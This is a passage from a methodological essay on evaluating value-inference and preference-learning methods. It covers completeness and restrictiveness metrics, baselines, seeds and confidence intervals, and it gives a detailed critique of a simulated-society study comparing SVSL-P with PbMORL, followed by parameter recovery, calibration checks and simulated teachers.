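For commuters who never make mistakes, the best shared value system gets 5 comparisons wrong and the two-group solution gets 2 wrong. The smallest possible error is 0, so the completeness of the two-group solution is (5 − 2) ÷ (5 − 0) = 0.6.

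Fudenberg and colleagues applied the ratio to 8,906 answers from 179 students, who stated the sure payment they considered equal in value to each of 50 lotteries. To estimate the smallest possible error, they used a lookup table that predicts the average answer to each lottery in the training data. Cumulative prospect theory, one of the models they tested, allows people to misjudge probabilities. These are the results:

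| Prediction rule | Squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of the lottery (naive rule) | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.67 | 11% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

No rule based on the lottery alone could reach an error of 0, because students gave different answers to the same lottery. Comparing an error of 67.38 with 0 therefore makes it look worse than it is.

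Completeness depends heavily on the naive rule. If the naive rule is chance instead of the shared value system, the two-group solution's completeness rises from 0.6 to 0.73, even though its predictions are the same.

Completeness depends just as much on the ceiling. When the commuters make mistakes with β at 1, the shared system matches 9.2 of the 15 comparisons on average, the two-group solution 12.3 and the best possible forecaster 12.8. The two-group solution then has a completeness of 0.86, although its accuracy has fallen from 87% to 82%. It does worst on two near-ties, which even the best forecaster often gets wrong. Researchers who assumed a ceiling of 15 instead of 12.8 would report a completeness of only 0.54.

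The choice of test questions also affects the ratio. Fudenberg and colleagues used three overlapping sets of games to test one model of how people play unfamiliar games. The model was 68% and 67% complete on two of the sets, but 97% complete on the third, which contained games where one action was clearly better than the others against an opponent who plays at random.

Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, adds that claims about a population and claims about individuals need different floors and ceilings. For a population, the naive forecaster knows only which answers are possible, while for an individual, the naive forecaster knows how the whole population answered but nothing particular about that person. The shared ranking BAC gets 10 comparisons right, which is the most anyone could get without knowing which commuter is answering. It is therefore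 100% complete as a description of the population, but 0% complete as a description of individuals, because there it is the naive rule.

### Restrictiveness

A model can be nearly complete because it would fit almost any data. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, test for this with random data sets that satisfy only basic conditions, such as a preference for more money over less. They fit the model to each one and compute:

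restrictiveness = average of (smallest error of model ÷ error of naive rule)

A score of 0 means the model can fit anything the conditions allow, and 1 means it fits random data no better than the naive rule does. Cumulative prospect theory scored only 0.29, so it is about 71% complete on random data, compared with 95% on real answers. Much of its success could therefore come from flexibility. A version without the parameter that bends the value of money was 91% complete on real answers and had a restrictiveness of 0.49, so that parameter adds only a little accuracy and makes the model much less restrictive. Fudenberg and colleagues consider this version a better model of risk preferences than another two-parameter version, which was 84% complete and had a restrictiveness of 0.43. They also found that a simple logit model of play in games fitted better and was more restrictive than a well-known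 theory of strategic reasoning.

The commuters' four-group solution has the same weakness. Suppose a coin toss decides each commuter's preference between each pair of routes, and the commuter then sticks to it. The rankings ABC, BAC, BCA and CBA match an average of 12.5 of these 15 arbitrary preferences, so their perfect score of 15 on the original commuters is less impressive than it looks. The four-group solution gets an average of 2.5 preferences wrong, while applying BAC to everyone gets 7.5 wrong. Dividing 2.5 by 7.5 gives a restrictiveness of about 0.33.

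Adding more routes would expose this flexibility. As the speed weight rises from 0 to 1, each pair of routes can change order at most once, so the linear formula can produce at most 46 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings of ten routes. A good fit to ten routes is therefore much stronger evidence than a good fit to three. Holding back repeated answers to the same questions would not expose the flexibility, because the arbitrary preferences are stable and the model can learn them.

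Einsiedler tests theories without fitting them to the new data, drawing their parameters instead from the range that earlier studies support. Cumulative prospect theory kept 66% of the completeness it had when fitted, and expected utility kept 85%. Disappointment aversion, a theory in which people compare outcomes with what they expected, kept 3%. Researchers could test value inference similarly by applying the value systems learned from one simulated society to another drawn from the same distribution, refitting only the assignment of agents to value systems.

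### Conditions of a fair comparison

Each method should receive the same observations and ask the same number of questions. Villin and Dimitrakakis's test of altruism did not meet the first condition, because the rival methods received observations of only one group of agents. The answers should also be equally informative, since "A is better than B by 4 points" contains more information than "A is better than B".

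Patterson and colleagues recommend setting the budget as a fixed number of steps instead of a fixed number of episodes. Otherwise one agent might spend 9,999 steps exploring in its first episode while another finishes in 100, and the agent that explored longer would seem to learn faster from then on.

**Equal tuning.** Most methods have settings that researchers choose before training, such as the size of each update. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, changing one setting raised the reward of three methods on one task from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which moved them ahead of a method that had scored higher. Patterson and colleagues advise testing the same number of configurations for every method. For example, if a method with one setting is tested at six values, a method with two settings could be tested at three values of one combined with two of the other.

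Tuning can also overfit to chance features of particular runs. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023) therefore recommends separate random seeds for tuning and testing. For value inference, it makes sense to use separate simulated societies for tuning and testing too. Even then, designers know their own method best, so Patterson and colleagues think it safer to give the baselines a small advantage.

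Some baselines must be adapted to suit the task. For example, a method built to infer one agent's weights cannot find groups by itself. Researchers can still use it by running it on each agent and clustering the results, but they should describe this as their own adaptation and not blame the original method if it fails. Including a task on which the method's designers reported good results can help researchers detect a poor adaptation.

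McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, recommend comparing new methods with both standard numerical techniques and other machine-learning methods. For value inference, the natural equivalents are a logit model and the strongest existing inference method. McGreivy and Hakim also want authors to explain how they chose their baselines and why the comparison is unbiased.

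### What random seeds leave out

A random seed fixes the sequence of random numbers that a program uses. Repeating an experiment with new seeds varies whatever those numbers control, typically the starting state of a neural network, the order of the training data and the agent's exploratory actions. Anything the experimenter fixed in advance stays the same. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) separates the "data seed", which controls how the data are split, from the seed for the model. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues found that data sampling and the choice of settings also had marked effects on results, and they advise varying as many such factors as possible.

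The choice of simulated society is another source of variation. If the experimenter sets the agents' weights once and runs the method with fifty seeds, the results measure how reliably the method learns that society, but not how it would do on one with different weights, group sizes or grounding.

*In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) gives a formula for the uncertainty of an average over seeds, environments and trajectories. Similar reasoning applies to S societies of N agents each, with m training runs per society:

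variance of average score = (variance between societies ÷ S) + (variance between runs ÷ (S × m)) + (variance between agents ÷ (S × N))

Suppose scores typically vary by 6 percentage points between societies, 3 between runs and 20 between agents, with 100 agents in each society. Ten runs on one society give a standard error of 6.4 points, while one run on each of ten societies gives 2.2 points. A researcher who looked only at the spread of the ten runs on one society would report a standard error of about 0.9 points, roughly a seventh of the true one.

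### Reporting the uncertainty

Results from only a few runs are unreliable. In *CRAX*, the 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two tasks, the interval from three seeds was narrower than the one from 20, because the first three runs happened to agree. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) also warns that bootstrap intervals from three runs are too narrow. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates that when runs vary by 5 percentage points, each method needs about 99 seeds to detect a gain of 2 points and 16 to detect a gain of 5.

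Pairing reduces the number of runs needed. Researchers give both methods the same societies, agents and questions, and analyse the difference in each pair of runs. If the two methods' scores have a correlation of 0.8, about 20 pairs can replace 99 separate runs per method. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) pairs its runs this way, using 50 shared seeds. Patterson and colleagues point out that one seed for the whole program is not enough to create true pairs. Two methods may draw different quantities of random numbers during setup, and then start from different conditions. The society, the agents' mistakes and the method should therefore each have its own seed.

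Treating every agent or comparison as independent makes results look too certain, because all the scores from one run depend on the same trained model. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) accounts for this with a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples the training seeds and then the test items within each seed. For simulated populations, researchers can resample societies with replacement, then runs and agents within each society, and recompute the difference between the methods. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences forms the confidence interval. If agents respond to one another, their scores are not independent, so researchers should resample only whole societies. Three societies are too few for this, because resampling them can produce only ten different combinations.

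When a study cannot account for a source of uncertainty, it can at least report the omission. *LLM-Based Hierarchical Coordinated Control with Continuation-Aware Policy Learning* (2026) states that its intervals cover the choice of test scenarios but not its five training seeds. It reports only the number of seeds on which the method was ahead, which was all five in every comparison but one.

The table sets out what each baseline can test and how researchers most often misuse it:

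| Baseline | Question answered | Common misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Is there anything to learn? | Using it when most agents give the same answer |
| Most common answer | Does the method know more than the majority view? | Using it when few agents answer the same questions |
| Equal weights | Do the weights matter at all? | Leaving the rule for ties unstated |
| One value system for all | Do individual differences matter? | Picking its weights arbitrarily, or testing only a sharply divided society |
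| Imitation or direct prediction | Do explicit values help? | Testing only familiar situations |
| Logit model | Is a more elaborate method necessary? | Leaving it out |
| Ablation | Which part does the work? | Removing a part without retuning the rest |
| Best rival | Is the method an advance? | Using untuned rivals or giving them less information |
| Oracle | Which missing knowledge causes the errors? | Treating its score as an upper limit |
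| Noise ceiling | How much room is left? | Assuming it is 100%, or equal to the share of repeated answers |

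## One comparison worked through: firefighters and a driving agent

In their 2026 study of simulated societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues compare a new method with an oracle, a simpler version of itself and another research team's method. The new method, SVSL-P (from "social value system learning"), uses pairwise comparisons to learn a shared grounding, a set of value systems, each agent's group and a policy for each group. The study is a good test case for the advice on baselines because its supplement gives enough detail to check what each baseline comparison can show.

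### Building the two societies

This version of Firefighters has 400 situations and 5 actions, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, but a good policy puts out the fire and rescues everyone in about 10. The values are again professionalism and proximity. Suppose a severe fire has trapped people in a building that the firefighter does not know. Evacuating someone earns 0.2 for professionalism and 1 for proximity, while containing the fire earns 0.8 and 0.2. On that step alone, containing the fire is better for any firefighter who gives professionalism a weight above about 0.57. Pointless actions, such as evacuating an empty building, earn −1 on both values.

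In the other environment, the Multivalued Car, a car crosses a grid of roads. Its values are achievement (reaching the destination), safety (respecting pedestrians) and comfort (avoiding bumps).

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues built both societies in the same way. They first trained policies on the true rewards with Envelope Q-Learning (EQL), which trains one network to act for any set of weights given as input. They tried 50 evenly spaced sets of weights and kept one set for each point on the Pareto front that EQL had found. This gave 5 value systems in Firefighters and 14 in the car environment. They created three agents for each value system in Firefighters and two for each in the car environment, so the societies had 15 and 28 agents.

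Each agent supplied 200 trajectories. In 80% of them it followed its own EQL policy, except for a random action about one time in ten. The other 20% came from a random policy. For each agent, the researchers drew 200 random pairs of these trajectories to compare by overall preference and 200 to compare by each value. The agents make mistakes in their actions, but the description mentions no errors in their comparisons. Half of each agent's comparisons went into training and half into testing. Every method ran ten times on the same data with different random seeds.

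### How SVSL-P works

SVSL-P uses one neural network per value to score each step of a trajectory. Each possible group has its own weights. The experimenter sets a maximum number of groups, which was 10 in Firefighters and 15 in the car environment. With the Firefighters settings, the method works as follows:

1. It fits the grounding, the weights and the groups to the stored comparisons until representativeness and the coherence of every value reach 0.85.
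2. It picks one group's weights at random, acts in the environment with its current policy for those weights, and stores what happens. Some of its actions are random, so that it explores.
3. Every 500 steps, it picks 11 agents and 300 pairs of trajectories from its own exploration. Each agent states which trajectory in a pair it prefers overall and which serves each value better.
4. It assigns each agent to the value system that matches most of its answers, adjusts the grounding and the weights to fit the new groups, and repeats both operations.
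5. It rescores the stored steps with the new grounding and improves the policy with EQL.

Exploration and policy learning continue for 200,000 steps, with a round of questions and regrouping every 500.

The regrouping in step 4 is a form of expectation-maximisation, which can settle on a poor grouping if it starts near one. The initial phase therefore keeps several candidate solutions and occasionally alters one at random, for example by adding or removing a group. The method prioritises accuracy about the values over accuracy about overall preferences. When coherence on a value falls below the best level so far, it increases the penalty for errors on that value. It also pushes the groups' predictions apart, and it merges two groups if their weights differ by less than 0.05 on every value.

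### What each comparison tests

EQL with the true rewards is the oracle, which shows how good the policies can be when there is nothing to infer. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used the same EQL run that had produced the agents, so the oracle's policies lie on the reference front by construction.

SVSL is the initial phase of SVSL-P on its own. It runs for 100 rounds on the stored comparisons, with no further questions. EQL then trains policies on the learned rewards. Comparing SVSL with SVSL-P is meant to show whether questions during training help.

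The external baseline is PbMORL, from *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2025). It learns policies for the whole Pareto front so that a user can choose the weights later, and it doesn't try to infer anyone's weights. A single teacher answers all its questions by comparing two pieces of trajectory and stating which is better under a given set of weights. For the commuters, this would mean saying whether route A or B is better for someone who puts 0.9 on speed, then for someone who puts 0.2 on it. Few people could answer such questions reliably, but in the experiments the teacher is a program that computes the answers from the true rewards.

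PbMORL uses the Bradley-Terry model to fit a score for each value to these answers, and trains its policy with EQL. Mu and colleagues prove that a perfect teacher provides enough information to find every policy on a convex front. With comparisons on one value at a time, PbMORL can also find policies that are not the best under any set of linear weights, like the commuters' route H. The proofs assume that the teacher's preferences never change or contradict one another.

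Mu and colleagues also used EQL with the true rewards as their oracle, but PbMORL sometimes beat it. On a simulated three-lane highway, PbMORL did better on both hypervolume and expected utility, which is the average score over random weights. EQL therefore had not found the best policy for the true rewards, and its score was not an upper limit. Mu and colleagues suggest that preferences guide learning better than raw rewards in complex tasks.

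PbMORL does not produce groups, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues added a grouping step. After training, they took as many sets of weights as there were agents (15 in Firefighters and 28 in the car environment) and spaced them evenly over the possible range. They then assigned each agent to the set that best matched its comparisons and dropped the sets with no agents.

### Firefighters: good agreement, useless policies

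Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues report these averages for Firefighters, where the last two columns describe the policies of the groups each method found:

| Method | Groups found (5 built in) | Test comparisons matched | Hypervolume | Maximum utility loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EQL with true rewards | – | – | 40.5 | 0 |
| SVSL | 2 | 0.915 | 0 | 46.7 |
| PbMORL | 2 to 4 | 0.922 | 31.4 | 1.24 |
| SVSL-P | 4 or 5 | 0.968 | 38.8 | 0.17 |

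SVSL matches almost as many comparisons as PbMORL, but its policies perform very badly. The best policies score roughly 5 to 8 points, so a loss of 46.7 means that SVSL's policies score around −40. No step can score below −1, so these policies must spend most of the 50 steps on pointless actions or with the firefighter incapacitated.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that SVSL's learned rewards failed to generalise. As with the commuters' untried route G, a likely cause is that the stored trajectories contain nothing like this behaviour, so no comparison corrects a reward that is too high. Agents that follow their own policies rarely take pointless actions, and a random policy seldom repeats one 40 times. In SVSL-P, the agents compare such trajectories soon after the policy starts to produce them, and their answers lower the reward.

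The Ray-Turi-style index is 0.074 for both SVSL and PbMORL, so it does not reveal the problem. The scores match because the index depends only on how the value systems rank the trajectories in the test.

SVSL-P's lead over PbMORL is large compared with the variation between seeds. Each difference in the table is at least five standard errors. But about half of the gap in hypervolume comes from the grouping step that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues added to PbMORL. When they scored all 15 of PbMORL's candidate policies instead of only those assigned to a group, its hypervolume rose from 31.4 to 35.4. Scoring all of SVSL-P's candidates raised its hypervolume only from 38.8 to 39.0. A better way of choosing groups might have brought PbMORL much closer to SVSL-P.

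Neither method reliably found the exact policies of the simulated agents. On average, 47.1% of SVSL-P's groups, or about two of its four in a typical run, had a policy on the true front, compared with 40.8% of PbMORL's. The misses were small, since even for the set of weights with the largest loss, the loss averaged only 0.17 points.

### The car: small gaps and missing groups

In the car environment, the methods are harder to separate. Hypervolume is in units of 100,000, and the coherence column gives achievement first, safety second and comfort third:

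| Method | Groups found (14 built in) | Test comparisons matched | Coherence by value | Hypervolume | Maximum utility loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EQL with true rewards | – | – | – | 1.233 | 0 |
| SVSL | 1 to 5 | 0.771 | 0.78, 0.68, 0.63 | 0.475 | 18.6 |
| PbMORL | 5 to 9 | 0.890 | 0.88, 0.75, 0.65 | 1.191 | 1.78 |
| SVSL-P | 4 to 6 | 0.908 | 0.89, 0.88, 0.75 | 1.175 | 1.52 |

SVSL-P matches 1.8 percentage points more of the comparisons than PbMORL, a difference of about three standard errors. PbMORL has higher hypervolume and SVSL-P has lower utility loss, but neither difference is larger than about 1.4 standard errors, so the results from ten seeds don't clearly show which method learns better behaviour here.

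SVSL-P's clearest advantage is in the grounding, especially for safety. But its grounding differs from the agents' judgements on a quarter of the comparisons about comfort. Ties between drives over equally bumpy roads may explain some of this. Still, SVSL-P has learned comfort, one of the three values, rather poorly, even though it matches 91% of overall preferences.

SVSL-P also finds only 4 to 6 of the 14 value systems. In the supplement, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that different weights in these environments, particularly Firefighters, often produce very similar or identical preferences over the available trajectories, which would make the true number of groups hard to recover from comparisons. But the 14 value systems were included because their policies occupy different points on the front, so an agent grouped with agents of another value system gets the group's policy, which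 may differ from its own.

The resulting loss to the agents is unknown, because maximum utility loss does not depend on which policy each agent received. Computing the regret of each of the 28 agents under its own group's policy would measure this loss without any new training.

### The missing floors

Neither table includes a baseline that uses a single value system for the whole society. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues included one in their 2025 study of train passengers. It matters even more here, because PbMORL uses only two groups in half of its Firefighters runs and still averages 0.922. If one value system matched 90% of the comparisons, the scores in the table would mostly reflect what the agents have in common.

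SVSL's figures give a lower limit for the missing score. In Firefighters, SVSL always finds two value systems, which disagree on 16.3% of the comparisons. Call their groups X and Y. Applying X's system to everyone would add errors only on comparisons by members of Y where the two systems disagree, and applying Y's system to everyone would add errors only on such comparisons by members of X. These two sets make up the 16.3%, so the better choice adds errors on at most half of it, or about 8 percentage points. A single value system would therefore match at least 83% of the comparisons, and one fitted to the whole society could do better.

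This floor is so high partly because some of the test pairs are easy. About 32% of the pairs compare a trajectory from an agent's own policy with a random one.

Completeness, the share of individual differences a method captures, depends on the floor, which the study does not report. With a floor of 0.83 and a ceiling of 1, the completeness of PbMORL is about 0.54 and that of SVSL-P about 0.81. With a floor of 0.90, they fall to 0.22 and 0.68. SVSL-P stays ahead in both cases. Running the method again with the maximum number of groups set to 1 would supply the floor.

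The behaviour scores also need a baseline. Judging by the published plot, the true front in Firefighters ends at about 7.5 points of professionalism and 4.0 of proximity. A single policy at that end would have a hypervolume of about 7.5 × 4.0 = 30, so the 31.4 for PbMORL's groups is hardly better than one well-chosen policy could achieve. SVSL-P's 38.8 is clearly better than that policy's score, though a policy from the middle of the front might come closer to it.

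An imitation baseline is also missing, and it could be strong in these environments. Each agent supplies 160 trajectories from its own policy. If random actions are drawn uniformly from the five options, about 92% of the actions in these Firefighters trajectories match the policy's recommended action. Copying the most common action in each situation would probably reproduce much of the policy wherever there are enough data. The 40 random trajectories would add noise without favouring any action.

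The study also trains and tests its policies in the same environment, so it offers no evidence about new situations, where explicit values should have the greatest advantage over imitation.

Another useful comparison would be with a method that learns a separate reward function for each agent, as the more recent *LEMUR* (2026) does for each teacher. If separate rewards predicted the held-out comparisons as well as SVSL-P does, the groups would be useful as a summary of the society but would not improve the predictions.

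### Unequal evidence

SVSL-P uses far more data than SVSL, as well as asking its questions at different times. In Firefighters, SVSL learns from 100 overall comparisons per agent, or 1,500 in total. SVSL-P starts with the same 1,500. According to the settings in the supplement, it then asks 11 agents to compare 300 pairs in each of 400 rounds, which adds 1.32 million comparisons. Its better policies could come from asking about the right trajectories, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues intend, or from having nearly 900 times as much data. Giving SVSL an extra 1.32 million comparisons of the original kind would separate these explanations. The supplement doesn't include this ablation, or one that removes the priority on the grounding or the merging of similar groups.

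PbMORL also received different evidence. It could not use the stored comparisons to learn its grounding, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues compensated with 250,000 training steps instead of 200,000. But the test comparisons come from the same trajectories as the stored ones, so SVSL-P had trained on comparisons like those in the test. SVSL-P also received direct answers about each value, which may explain much of its advantage in coherence. PbMORL could have used those answers unchanged, because asking which trajectory is more professional is the same as asking which is better with a weight of 1 on professionalism and 0 on proximity.

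Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues argue that SVSL-P needs less demanding feedback than PbMORL, because agents answer only about their own preferences and their own understanding of the values. Each question is easier for a person to answer, but there are more of them. In Firefighters, PbMORL's settings imply about 1.5 million answers, while SVSL-P's imply nearly 4 million, since each pair requires one answer about the overall preference and two about single values. An average member of the society would have to judge 88,000 pairs, which would take about 367 hours at five seconds per answer. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that real applications would need far fewer questions, and they list reducing the number as an aim for future work.

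### Agents that fit the method

The simulated agents satisfy the main assumptions of SVSL-P. They share one grounding, they combine the values with the linear formula, and agents with the same value system have identical weights. A real group would contain people with similar but unequal weights, so its boundaries would be less clear. The results show that SVSL-P can learn a useful model of a simulated society that meets its assumptions. They provide no evidence about societies in which people disagree about what counts as safe or refuse to trade one value for another.

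EQL produces the agents' behaviour and the reference front, serves as the oracle, and trains the policies for all three methods. If EQL misses part of the front, no agent will have the values that belong there, and no method will score lower for missing it. This affects the scores for matched comparisons less, because the answers depend on the true rewards and EQL only affects which trajectories the agents compare. With 400 situations and 5 actions, Firefighters is small enough for researchers to compute the best policies exactly. Using those policies for the agents and the front would remove the dependence on EQL in that environment.

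The study also never compares the inferred weights with the true ones. In one Firefighters run, SVSL-P gave its four groups weights on professionalism of 0.002, 0.320, 0.548 and 1, but the study does not list the true weights of the five value systems beside them. The comparison would need some care, because the agents' answers do not determine the scale of one value relative to the other. In Firefighters, the networks can only produce scores between −1 and 1, the same range as the true rewards, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

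Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call the variation between runs a weakness and suggest averaging several learned reward functions to reduce it. They also want to extend the method to non-linear value systems, to value systems that change with the situation, and to agents with their own groundings.

The ten seeds all use the same agents and stored comparisons, so the standard errors above do not cover variation between societies. Testing more societies would be practical. The slowest experiments took about 7.1 hours for five seeds run at once on a laptop, so running SVSL-P once on each of ten different car societies would take about 14 hours, plus the time to create the agents.

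## Simulated agents that break the method's assumptions

The simulated firefighters and drivers choose just as SVSL-P assumes. Researchers who work on inverse problems, such as locating a hidden object from the waves it reflects, distrust such tests. They call it an "inverse crime" to create test data with the same model used to interpret the data. Wirgin (2004), in *The inverse crime*, traces the term to a textbook by Colton and Kress, who warned that such tests make the problem trivial.

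The usual precaution is to generate the data with a different model from the one the method uses. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, which covers imaging an object's interior from electrical measurements, recommends an independent model or at least a much finer grid. *AdjointFlow* (2026) describes a method trained on data from one numerical scheme and tested on data from less accurate ones. In these fields, both models approximate the same known physics. The equivalent for value inference is to simulate agents that choose by a different rule from the one the method assumes.

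Wirgin thinks the inverse crime is sometimes worth committing. In one of his examples, a method has to locate a mirror from a wave that it reflects. Even when the same model generates and interprets the data, infinitely many positions fit a measurement at one frequency, and a second frequency is needed to identify the right one. The test therefore reveals an ambiguity that exists even when the model is right. Similarly, Roadworld's drivers followed the linear formula, but the method still inferred the wrong weights. A method that fails on agents that match its assumptions is unlikely to work on agents that don't.

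### Parameter recovery and model recovery

Psychologists routinely use this kind of test before they fit a model to real people. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, describe parameter recovery in three steps:

1. Simulate agents with known parameters, such as speed weights between 0 and 1.
2. Fit the same model to the simulated choices.
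3. Plot the recovered parameters against the true ones.

The plot matters because a correlation can hide a bias. A method that halved every weight would still have a correlation of 1. *How the self-concept structures social role learning* reports correlations of 0.948 and 0.996 for two parameters across 200 simulated datasets, which don't rule out a bias. Recovery can also depend on the range of the parameters. Wilson and Collins simulated people choosing 1,000 times between two slot machines, and recovered β well only between about 1 and 10. Above that range, agents almost always choose the better machine, so their behaviour hardly depends on the exact value of β.

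Wilson and Collins call successful recovery a best-case scenario, since the processes behind real behaviour are probably much more complex than any model. They also simulated agents that learned which machine paid better but favoured the one on the left. A model that omitted this side bias treated it as noise and recovered both β and the learning speed poorly. Adding one parameter for the bias made all the estimates much more accurate.

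Model recovery tests whether researchers can tell which rule produced the behaviour. They simulate agents with each candidate rule, fit every rule to every dataset, and count how often each rule fits best. The counts form a confusion matrix, with a row for each rule that generated data and a column for each rule that could fit best. If recovery is perfect, all cases lie on the diagonal. *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating* does this for 12 models, using parameters estimated from real participants, and reports strong recovery for nearly all of them.

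Wilson and Collins compared five models of the slot-machine task. When the simulated choices were noisy, data from random choosers always fitted the random model best, but data from the most complex model were correctly identified only 30% of the time. Researchers with real data need to know how likely each model is to have produced the data, given which one fits best. Wilson and Collins call the table of these probabilities an inversion matrix. If the five models are equally likely to begin with, the probability that the best-fitting model produced the data is only 54% for the random model, because noisy data from the other models often look random, and 97% for the most complex model.

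For the commuters, the candidate rules might include the linear formula and a strict ranking that puts speed before thrift. Both rules can rank the routes in the order A, B, C, so a confusion matrix based on those three routes would show that the data cannot distinguish the two rules.

Comparing models also cannot show that all of them are wrong. Wilson and Collins describe an example from Palminteri and colleagues (2017), in which an agent learns which option is better and switches when the better option changes. A model that repeats past choices fits this agent's data better than one that reacts to the last reward. But when researchers simulate the repeating model, it never switches in response to rewards, so it doesn't reproduce the behaviour they wanted to explain. Researchers should therefore also simulate the best-fitting model and compare its behaviour with the original data.

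### Simulation-based calibration

Some methods report a range of plausible weights instead of a single estimate. A Bayesian method starts with a prior distribution, which gives the plausibility of each weight before any data, and uses the data to update it to a posterior distribution. One simulated agent is not enough to check the result, because a correct method can miss the true weight and a faulty one can include it. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) points out that a correct 95% interval misses 5% of the time. A faulty program can avoid missing altogether by always giving an interval from 0 to 1.

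Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, check many agents at once. For the commuters, their procedure would be:

1. Draw a true speed weight at random from the prior.
2. Simulate a commuter with that weight and record the answers.
3. Run the method on the answers and draw 99 weights from its posterior.
4. Count how many of the 99 are below the true weight.
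5. Repeat for many commuters and plot a histogram of the counts.

If the program is correct, every count from 0 to 99 is equally likely and the histogram is flat. A hump in the middle means the posteriors are too wide, and a U shape means they are too narrow, so the method is overconfident. If the method's weights are too low on average, the true weights rank too high and the histogram slopes upwards. Talts and colleagues suggest about 20 repetitions per bar, so a histogram with 20 bars requires 400 simulated commuters. This takes little computation for three routes, but *Black-box Bayesian inference for economic agent-based models* (2022) warns that the check becomes infeasible for large agent-based models when used with one standard estimation technique.

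A method can work well for most weights in the prior but badly for those that fit a particular person. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) therefore adapts the procedure to check the inference for the data researchers have observed.

A flat histogram shows only that the computation is right for the assumed model. Talts and colleagues stress that it does not guarantee that the model is rich enough to capture the truth. A program could produce a flat histogram for commuters who follow the linear formula and still report a wrong answer with high confidence for a commuter who does not.

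### Teachers that make mistakes

B-Pref, the 2021 benchmark with simulated humans, was an early attempt to vary the way agents answer. Lee and colleagues objected that earlier tests had used simulated "teachers" with perfect preferences. They built six teachers, each of which compares two clips of behaviour:

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the clip with the higher true reward |
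| Stoc | Follows the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1 |
| Mistake | Answers like Oracle, but reverses 10% of its answers |
| Skip | Gives no answer if both clips are poor |
| Equal | Calls the clips equal if their rewards are close |
| Myopic | Multiplies a step's reward by 0.9 for every step that follows it in the clip |

The myopic teacher judges a clip mostly by how it ends. In a 50-step clip, the length used for the walking tasks, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the total weight, and the first step carries about 0.6% as much weight as the last step.

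Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs for each condition. PrefPPO is their version of Christiano and colleagues' 2017 method. PEBBLE, a newer algorithm, rescores all its past experience whenever the learned reward changes. For the walking tasks, the main score was the true reward the algorithm earned, divided by the true reward earned by ordinary reinforcement learning trained on the true reward function. PEBBLE outperformed PrefPPO in most environments.

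Both algorithms learned fairly well from Oracle, Skip and Equal, but often did badly with Mistake and Stoc, the teachers that can give wrong answers. Training the algorithms to be less certain of each answer, a standard remedy, hardly helped. On the harder walking task, with a four-legged robot, Skip and Equal were more useful than Oracle, possibly because Oracle must pick the better clip even when the two are almost equally good, which exaggerates a trivial difference.

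The result for Stoc shows that noise and misspecification are different problems. Both algorithms assume that the teacher follows the Bradley-Terry model, which is true of Stoc but not of Oracle. They still learned better from Oracle because its answers contain no errors. A drop in performance with a noisy teacher is therefore not evidence that the assumed choice model is wrong.

B-Pref changes one thing at a time, which isolates each effect but leaves out combinations, such as a short-sighted teacher who also makes mistakes. Its scores measure only the behaviour an algorithm learns. Lee and colleagues separately plotted the learned and true rewards for PEBBLE with the Oracle teacher, and found them reasonably well aligned apart from scale.

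### Agents with different kinds of values

All six of B-Pref's teachers have one fixed reward function and differ only in how they answer. Agents can also differ from a method's assumptions in what they value. These examples show what a method would infer from a commuter's choices if it knew the route scores and assumed fixed weights:

| Departure | Commuter | Inferred speed weight |
|---|---|---|
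| A minimum requirement | Has a speed weight of 0.9 but refuses any route with a thrift score below 3, and so takes B | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Context-dependent values | Has a weight of 0.9 when late and 0.2 otherwise, and so takes A on half of all mornings and C on the other half | 0.5 |
| Changing values | Has a weight of 0.9 until June and 0.2 afterwards, and so takes A for six months and C for six months | 0.5 |
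| A different grounding | Has a weight of 0.9 but gives A a speed score of only 5, having often met traffic there, and so takes B | 0.4 to 0.6 |

The estimate of 0.5 for the context-dependent commuter is an average that makes B the best route. With β = 1, it predicts B on 58% of mornings, although this commuter never takes B.

Each broken assumption would show up in different data. The commuter with a different grounding says that B is faster than A, so questions about single values would reveal the disagreement and lower the coherence score. Recording whether the commuter was late would explain the context-dependent choices. Researchers can detect changing values by holding back the latest months for testing. If they hold back random mornings instead, the test won't reveal the change, because the training and test data contain the same mixture of old and new values.

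The 2026 study of simulated societies by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues includes none of these four departures. Adding them would be easy because the agents' answers come from a formula that the experimenters can edit. They could start with 10% of the agents breaking one assumption, raise the share in steps, and report how quickly each method's scores fall.

### How much a wrong model of choice matters

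*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) aimed to determine exactly which errors each common model of choice can tolerate. Skalse and Abate later concluded in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

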